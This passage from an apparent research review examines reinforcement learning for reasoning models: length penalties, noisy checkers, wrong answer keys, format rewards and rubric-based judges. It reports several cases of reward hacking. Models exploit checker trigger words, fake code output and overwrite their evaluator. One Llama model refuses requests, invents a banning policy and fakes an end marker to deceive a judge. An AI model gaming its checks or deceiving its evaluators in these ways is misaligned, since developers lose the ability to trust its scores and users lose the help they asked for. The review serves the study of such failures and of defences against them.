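The last result matches what Nohara and colleagues saw with GFPO. In both cases, long wrong answers went unpenalized and responses grew longer, which supports Liu and colleagues' view that weak penalties on long wrong answers encourage more of them. The first result shows that including wrong answers in the update also prevents a collapse. Without them, the update compares only short correct answers with long correct ones, and the model learns to favor short answers whether or not they are correct.

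Whether a method seems to work also depends on how many tokens the test allows. A stronger length penalty from Kimi K1.5 did best with a limit of 2,000 tokens but hurt accuracy at 32,000.

Wu and colleagues then trained seven Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, mostly on the easier problems. Responses to the 2025 AIME became 14% to 47% shorter. Average accuracy rose for six models and stayed the same for the seventh. The smallest model gained the most, from 13.3% to 24.6%. Pass@8 fell for three of the larger models. The largest drop was from 83.3% to 76.7%, or two problems out of 30. Shortening responses may therefore reduce their variety even when average accuracy doesn't fall.

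### Alternating between short and long

*SIRI* (Wen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) alternately lowers and raises the maximum response length during training, and leaves the right-or-wrong reward unchanged. Over a cycle of 640 steps, the limit falls smoothly from 16,384 tokens to 8,192 and rises again. The low limit is meant to make the model drop redundant reasoning, and the high limit to give it room to explore.

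The researchers trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for three cycles. For comparison, they trained another copy with a limit of about 8,000 tokens followed by one of about 16,000:

| Training | AIME 2024 | Tokens | AIME 2025 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 12,333 | 21.5% | 12,264 |
| Short limit once, then long | 42.8% | 10,453 | 30.9% | 10,352 |
| SIRI, after the last shortening | 40.4% | 7,093 | 29.6% | 6,509 |
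| SIRI, after the last lengthening | 43.6% | 10,049 | 32.2% | 9,739 |

Most of the improvement over the starting model also came from the simpler schedule. SIRI's final model scored only 0.8 and 1.3 points higher than that. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.5 points lower on the 2024 contest and 4.6 points higher on the 2025 one. The clearer benefit is in the shortened version, which came within 2.4 points of the simpler schedule on the 2024 AIME with a third fewer tokens. (The paper's abstract claims a 46.9% reduction in tokens for the 2024 contest, but that figure matches the 2025 results. The reduction for 2024 was 42.5%.)

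The accuracy of the shortened versions rose over successive cycles from 33.3% to 38.1% and then 40.4%, while their responses shrank from 8,065 tokens to 7,266 and then 7,093. So a model can improve while writing less. Cycles of 320 and 480 steps did worse because accuracy dropped sharply as the limit fell.

### Measuring careful reasoning

A response can be long because the model checks its work, corrects an earlier step or tries another method, or because it restates the problem or repeats itself. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by token count, so they look for signs of particular behaviors in the text.

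Researchers usually identify reflection in a model's reasoning by counting certain words. Wen and colleagues treat "wait" and "hold on" as signs of checking and backtracking, and "alternatively" as a sign of trying another approach. Liu and colleagues left out "wait" because it too often appeared where the model wasn't reflecting on its work. They searched for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", but these also produced false matches. One response included a plan to increase a number and "check again", which was just the next step in a search. They therefore had GPT-4o mini read the responses too, and counted only cases that both methods identified. GPT-4o mini also made mistakes, such as labelling a straightforward solution as self-reflection.

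With this combined measure, they found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, already showed self-reflection. Reinforcement learning made it more frequent.

Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. For nearly half the questions, the responses with reflection were no more accurate. Comparing responses to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty, but a model may reflect more when an attempt is already going wrong, so reflection could help even if the responses containing it are no more accurate.

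SIRI changes the behavior through training. The word "wait" became rarer when the limit fell and more common when it rose, in both correct and wrong responses, while "alternatively" stayed about as frequent. Correct responses used both words about as often at the end of the third cycle as at the end of the second, yet accuracy was higher. More frequent checking can't explain that improvement, although better checking might.

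Wu and colleagues give examples suggesting that some checks are useful and some other text is not. The model that collapsed after training on hard problems stopped double-checking its answers. The model whose responses were successfully shortened dropped phrases such as "Hmm" and "Let me think" and wrote out its derivations more directly. But in each case, many other features of the responses also changed.

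None of these experiments changes checking alone. To show that checking causes correct answers, researchers could stop an attempt partway, insert or remove a check, and compare how often the model then succeeds. Some studies come closer by intervening after training. Nohara and colleagues cite work by Ghosal and colleagues, who found that making a model reason for longer, without further training, can lower its accuracy because its answers become more scattered. This intervention changes the amount of reasoning rather than a particular behavior. UFO's "try again" message leads models to correct some of their mistakes, but they also learn from it that their previous answer was wrong, which a model checking its own work has to find out itself.

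## Rewards earned by style, formatting or a mistaken checker

A response can earn its reward with text that doesn't help solve the problem, or with a wrong answer that the checker accepts. These flaws do the most damage on hard problems, where the model almost never earns the reward by being correct, so training mostly reinforces whatever else earns it.

### When the checker accepts wrong answers

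Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also 2% of wrong ones. If the true pass rate is p and the checker accepts a share f of wrong answers, the share of accepted attempts that are wrong is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{p+f(1-p)}$$

At a pass rate of 1%, 10,000 attempts include 100 correct ones and 9,900 wrong ones. The checker accepts 198 of the wrong ones, so about two thirds of the accepted attempts are wrong.

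| True pass rate | Pass rate the checker reports | Accepted attempts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 2% |
| 10% | 12% | 15% |
| 1% | 3% | 66% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 95% |

False acceptances also produce more mixed groups. When a model makes eight attempts at a problem it solves 1% of the time, a perfect checker would produce a mixed group 8% of the time, while this checker produces one 21% of the time. Most of these groups contain a single accepted attempt, and GRPO gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65 whether it is right or wrong.

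*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* describes models trained to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets a written specification. During training, the verified reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. For example, if a specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. After the flawed tasks were removed, a new run in which the model could revise its work raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

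### Random errors and exploitable ones

The harm depends on whether the model can learn to trigger the checker's errors. If the errors are random, a wrong attempt earns f on average and a correct one earns 1 − n, where n is the share of correct answers the checker rejects. The difference is

$$J = 1 - f - n$$

Without the division by the standard deviation, the average update is J times what it would be with a perfect checker. In the example J is 0.98, so it shrinks by only 2%, even on the problem where two thirds of accepted attempts are wrong. The accepted wrong attempts are a random sample of all wrong attempts, and the penalties on the rejected ones outweigh the rewards on the accepted ones.

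Dividing by the standard deviation makes random checker errors more harmful on hard problems, because false acceptances raise the standard deviation. In large groups, a problem with a 1% pass rate keeps only 57% of the weight it would have with a perfect checker, while a problem the model solves half the time keeps 98%.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of checker errors and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning. In one of these studies, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without the errors. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30%, even though J (the rate at which the checker accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones) was still 0.4.

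Systematic errors are more dangerous because a model can learn to produce whatever the checker wrongly accepts. If a shortcut always passes the check, an attempt that uses it earns 1, while an ordinary attempt earns p on average, where p is the model's pass rate on the problem. The shortcut therefore gains 1 − p, which is 0.99 on a problem with a 1% pass rate but only 0.1 on one with a 90% pass rate. A shortcut that works half the time gains 0.5 − p, which is positive only on problems the model solves less than half the time.

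In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately added errors to an accurate checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Random errors mostly delayed learning. Rejecting correct answers in a certain format also mostly delayed it, because the model learned to avoid that format. They then made the checker accept any response that contained a particular word, and the result depended on the word.

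When the word was "Certainly", the model mostly kept its reasoning and added the word at the start. Accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", the model wrote Python-like code and made up the code's output. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. Accuracy could collapse completely even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start of training, so an error rate measured in advance does not reliably predict the outcome.

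Once nearly every response passes, the rewards in a group are equal and learning stops. This happened with a checker that accepted answers close to the right one. By about step 50, it accepted almost every wrong answer, and accuracy stopped improving.

Models don't exploit every systematic error. In a study of programming exercises that Gupta and Joshi describe, errors from incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2. In a study by Wu and Tang, models could overwrite the program that evaluated them. Cheating succeeded most readily when models earned little reward honestly, and one small model ended up cheating 99.9% of the time.

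### How extra weight magnifies the errors

Suppose half the problems have a true pass rate of 1% and half have one of 50%, and the checker again accepts 2% of wrong answers. The table shows how much of the total push toward accepted attempts goes to wrong ones, assuming large groups:

| Weighting | Share that goes to wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Undivided rule | 9% |
| GRPO | 18% |
| F-GRPO, γ = 1 | 28% |
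| Linear-R | 45% |

With groups of eight, the share is about 11% for GRPO and 20% for Linear-R, because many groups on the hard problems contain no accepted attempt. If the errors are random, penalties on other wrong attempts offset this reinforcement on average. If the errors share a feature the model can reproduce, the model learns that feature faster when hard problems get extra weight.

The experiments that support such weights don't test this risk well. Heckel and colleagues found Linear-R's clearest gain on number puzzles, where a program can check the arithmetic exactly.

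### Wrong answer keys

A wrong answer key can make a problem look permanently hard. Even if a model solved it correctly nine times in ten, the checker would reject all nine solutions, and the measured pass rate would stay near zero however much the model improved. GRPO would provide no training signal for most of these attempts, while Linear-R would give each one an advantage of −1 and push the model away from correct solutions.

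Selecting hard problems concentrates answer-key errors. If 20 of 1,000 problems have wrong keys and training uses only the hardest 100, those 20 can make up a fifth of the training set. Sampling by failure rate also gives them the highest possible chance of selection.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong answer key inactive if the model never matches it and active if the model sometimes does. Inactive keys waste attempts, and active keys reinforce a particular wrong answer. In theory a language model gives every possible answer some probability, so in practice a key counts as active if its wrong answer turns up among the sampled attempts.

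After GRPO training on 800 mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 44.5 on six benchmarks when 10% of the problems had inactive wrong answer keys, and 36.1 when half had wrong keys. Part of the drop may come from having fewer usable problems.

Online Label Refinement addresses wrong answer keys by replacing a key with the model's most common answer if that answer's share of attempts is rising and it has also been the most common answer over the run so far. With half the keys wrong, the method raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.9. Across error rates from 10% to 90%, the average gain was 3.6 points for inactive keys and 3.9 for active ones.

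The method is least trustworthy on hard problems. Its theoretical justification assumes that the model starts out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong answer in the key. On a problem the model usually fails, a mistake can easily be more common than the correct answer, and the method could then replace a correct answer in the key with that mistake.

Researchers disagree about how much harm wrong answer keys do. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found no safe level. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy in that study fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. The average response also shrank from 1,343 tokens with clean data to 932 with all keys wrong. But *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models tolerated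 up to 70% wrong keys in mathematics and science, while Llama got worse at 50%.

Gupta and Joshi attribute much of the conflict in this literature to the type of error, since random errors do less harm than answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes. Both papers here used the model's own mistakes, so the type of error can't explain their disagreement. They may disagree partly because they differ on how large a loss counts as harm. Some keys treated as wrong may also have been right, which would make the errors look less harmful than they are. When Zhu and Kang rechecked theirs, 16.4% were correct.

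### How often real checkers are wrong

Gupta and Joshi collected these error rates:

| Checker and test | Correct answers it rejected | Wrong answers it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program, MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model, MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Weak judge, medical rubrics | 6.8% | 10.3% |
| Weak judge, science rubrics | 4.4% | 19.8% |

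With the language model checker's error rates, 98% of accepted attempts would be wrong if the true pass rate were 1%, compared with 29% if it were 50%. These figures are averages over fixed sets of answers, but a model in training can drift toward answers that fool the checker. In one training run, 94% of responses became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the checker accepted as correct.

Rule-based checkers usually err by rejecting correct answers, often because of notation. One audit tested four configurations of common mathematics checkers on the same set of correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms, and they accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. One configuration also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

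Rejecting correct responses can also make hard problems look harder than they are. One checker that worked without reference answers rejected 49% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest quarter. If a checker used in training did the same, the measured pass rate on the hardest problems would be about half the true rate.

### Format rewards

A format reward gives a small bonus for putting the answer where the checker can find it, such as between certain tags. Early in training, the model may solve problems correctly but lose the reward because the checker can't extract its answers. Changing the extraction method can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points.

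On a hard problem, attempts may earn different rewards only because of their format. Suppose the model is correct 1% of the time and uses the required format half the time. In about 92% of groups of eight attempts, every answer is wrong but only some attempts have the right format. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so in these groups a format bonus of 0.1 has as much effect as a bonus of 1.

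Unlike a reward for length, a format reward soon stops affecting training. Once every attempt has the right format, they all earn the same bonus, and subtracting the group mean removes it. The main risk is early in training, when the model has had few successes and the bonus can dominate the training signal.

Heckel and colleagues left out the 0.1 format reward from the original countdown experiment and found they didn't need it. The prompt already described the tags and gave an example of a correctly formatted answer. The correctness reward also enforces format indirectly, since a correct answer outside the tags earns nothing. A model that almost never produced the required format might still benefit from a separate format reward.

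A rise in accuracy may come partly from learning the format. To find out how much, developers can train another copy of the model with the format reward alone. They should also test more than one family of models, because some improve even with meaningless rewards. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. They did little for Llama models or made them worse.

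### Length as a substitute for quality

Judges trained on human preferences had a related problem before RLVR became common. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied Llama-7B models trained with PPO to answer questions and hold conversations. They grouped responses by length in steps of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, a set of questions with human ratings, only 2% of the total reward gain occurred within these groups, and the rest came from longer responses.

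They then replaced the learned judge with a reward that depended only on length L and a target length:

$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{L}{L_{\text{target}}} - 1\right|$$

The reward was highest at the target and fell on either side. A set of language models compared the results with responses from before reinforcement learning:

| | WebGPT | Stack (technical questions) | RLCD (conversations) |
|---|---|---|---|
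| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with learned judge | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, training with the length reward changed more than length. It gave an average of 118 tokens and a win rate of 56%, while picking the longest of eight responses from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48%. The evaluators may have preferred longer responses, but that can't fully explain the higher win rate after training.

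Singhal and colleagues also rebalanced the preference data so that people's choices no longer favored longer responses. On WebGPT, the judge then stopped scoring longer responses higher, but its accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, because it had few useful cues other than length.

These results come from older models and older judges that scored overall quality. An RLVR checker that compares final answers doesn't reward length itself, although the length bias in GRPO's loss can still make responses longer.

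### Gaming a rubric

Developers now use rubrics to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a single correct answer. A rubric lists what a good response should contain, and a language model scores the response against it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly a model learns to exploit a judge's preferences. They kept the rubric score and added 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise.

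They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs:

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step when exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
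| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Words of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad responses during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means it was more common in good ones. Within each dataset, the model exploited a feature sooner when its odds ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the real task already reinforces features that are more common in good responses. The evidence is limited to six runs with one small model, but their suggestion would also explain why a mostly sensible reward can lead a model to exploit a flaw in that reward.

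Once the model began exploiting a feature, the feature usually spread quickly. The exception was the output format, which the model could produce only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly.

Exploitation hurt performance on the tasks themselves. Training without the self-praise bonus raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with it lowered the score to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares responses, the model that learned to praise itself on the instruction task scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the one trained without the bonus, so a second judge may not detect the problem.

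### Judges that reason

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to fool. They treated gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the gold standard. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, then used those judges to train other models.

Models trained with judges that gave a score without reasoning eventually earned high scores from those judges but did worse and worse according to gpt-oss-120b. This happened with judges of every size from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Using a larger judge only delayed the decline, and giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each prompt didn't prevent it.

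Models trained with reasoning judges kept earning higher scores from gpt-oss-120b, and one did so by learning to deceive it. This model, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, refused the user's request, inserted text that seemed to mark the end of the response, and then praised the refusal. It also made up a policy banning whatever the user had asked for. Liu and colleagues found this strategy in all of the more than 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the judge's instructions to warn about it, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

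The strategy also earned inflated scores from a different judge on a different test. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses, the model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The other two models trained in this way scored lower, so the result doesn't show that every reasoning judge leads to this behavior.

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on existing responses didn't predict how well it would train a model. The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had an agreement score of 89.7 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had 85.9, but only the smaller judge trained models that gpt-oss-120b scored highly. Another 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, which hadn't learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, had an agreement score of 85.1, and its models failed in the same way as those trained by judges that didn't reason.

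### Vestigial reasoning

Reinforcement learning can also preserve text that does no work. Some researchers call this vestigial reasoning, by analogy with organs that have lost their function. GRPO reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including detours and stock phrases. If a phrase appears in a share a of correct attempts and a share b of wrong ones, the total advantage of the attempts that contain it is proportional to

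$$q(1-q)(a-b)$$

where q is the group's success rate. A useless phrase that is equally common in correct and wrong attempts therefore gets no push in either direction on average, and training has no reason to remove it. A phrase that happens to go along with success becomes more common, whether or not it helps.

Chance plays a larger part on hard problems. When only one attempt at a problem succeeds, it gets a large advantage, which also strongly reinforces phrases in it that had nothing to do with the answer. These accidental effects tend to cancel out over many problems, but less so when there are few successes to average over.

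A model's written reasoning can also stop being useful during training. In one informal experiment, a model learned to approve or reject loan applications according to a hidden rule, such as the applicant's nationality. At first, its reasoning may have helped it find the rule. After training, it gave mostly the same answers when the researchers made it answer without reasoning. The rule was simple enough to apply without writing anything, so the result doesn't show that long solutions to difficult math problems are equally unnecessary.

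Removing the reasoning in this way is the simplest test. To test part of a response, researchers can delete one passage, let the model continue from that point many times, and compare its accuracy with and without the passage. They can also replace the passage with filler of the same length. If the model does as well with the filler, it needed at most the extra tokens, not the passage's content.

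If accuracy stays the same without the passage, that is good evidence that the passage did not help the model answer correctly. A drop is harder to interpret, because the edited text may be unlike anything the model saw in training. Small effects also take many samples to detect. If the model is right half the time, the difference in accuracy between 100 attempts with the passage and 100 without it has a standard error of 7 percentage points. With 1,000 of each, it is about 2 points.

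A length penalty would probably remove some vestigial text, but it might also remove useful reasoning. Some researchers oppose such penalties because they worry that pressure to be brief would teach models to choose words carefully and hide information in them, which would make the reasoning harder for people to monitor.

### Defences and their costs

The easiest defence is to change the reward code so that it calculates advantages from the checker's verdicts alone, then adds a capped bonus for format or style. If all eight attempts fail and four earn a format bonus of 0.1, including the bonus in the reward before dividing by the group's standard deviation gives advantages of +1 and −1. Subtracting the group mean from the bonus and adding the result after the division gives +0.05 and −0.05. Capping the reward itself isn't enough, because the division would undo the cap. This defence also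 doesn't help if the checker accepts wrong answers.

If scores rise overall but not among responses of similar length, the model may be earning reward by writing more. Checking this takes little extra compute because it uses responses that training has already produced, but it needs enough responses of similar length from before and after training. Singhal and colleagues had too few on two datasets and had to train again with a stronger KL penalty. In mathematics, longer reasoning can also be the reason an answer is correct, so a gain that disappears in this comparison may still be real.

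Audits take more work, but developers can limit them to accepted answers on problems the model rarely solves. If a model makes 8,000 attempts at problems it solves 1% of the time, a checker that accepts 2% of wrong answers will accept about 238 attempts, of which 80 are correct and 158 are wrong. A person or a stronger checker can find the wrong ones by examining only the accepted attempts, which are about 3% of the total.

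The second check has to make different mistakes from the first. If it accepts 2% of the 158 wrong attempts, only 4% of the attempts still counted as successes are wrong. If it makes many of the same mistakes and accepts half of the wrong attempts, that share is about 50%. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine language models used as judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

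A wrong answer key causes correct answers to be marked as failures, so auditing successes doesn't reveal it. A developer can look for wrong keys among problems where the model is always marked wrong but most attempts give the same answer. Sometimes the shared answer will be a common mistake, so someone still has to check the key.

Gupta and Joshi report what several other defences achieved:

| Defence | Result | Cost |
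|---|---|---|
| A small model rechecks answers that a rule-based program rejects | 2.6 to 2.8 points higher accuracy | 6% more time per step |
| A larger combination of rules and a model | 2.3 points higher accuracy | 25.7% more training time |
| Repairing the 18 worst sets of programming tests | About half as many expected false acceptances | 16 sampled programs per task, plus repairs |
| Training a judge to reject text that fools it | False acceptances per run fell from 655 to 42 on average | Extra training for the judge |
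| Using an accurate checker every second step | Prevented collapse on arithmetic | An accurate checker for half the steps |

Rechecking rejected answers recovers correct solutions but can't catch wrong ones that the first checker accepted. The retrained judge was still vulnerable to new text and accepted 9% to 31% of wrong answers that contained it. Even when an accurate checker was used every second step, the model in the arithmetic experiment kept using the word that triggered the error.

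Developers can at least use monitoring to decide when to stop training. Wang and colleagues built a program in which a language model compares early and late responses, hypothesizes what changed, and searches for the step where the change began. The program had access to the scores and rubrics but not the hidden bonus. In the six runs with exploitation, its estimates were off by an average of 20 steps. A simpler monitor that examined each step separately missed three of the six, because self-praise in a response may look normal unless it is compared with earlier responses.
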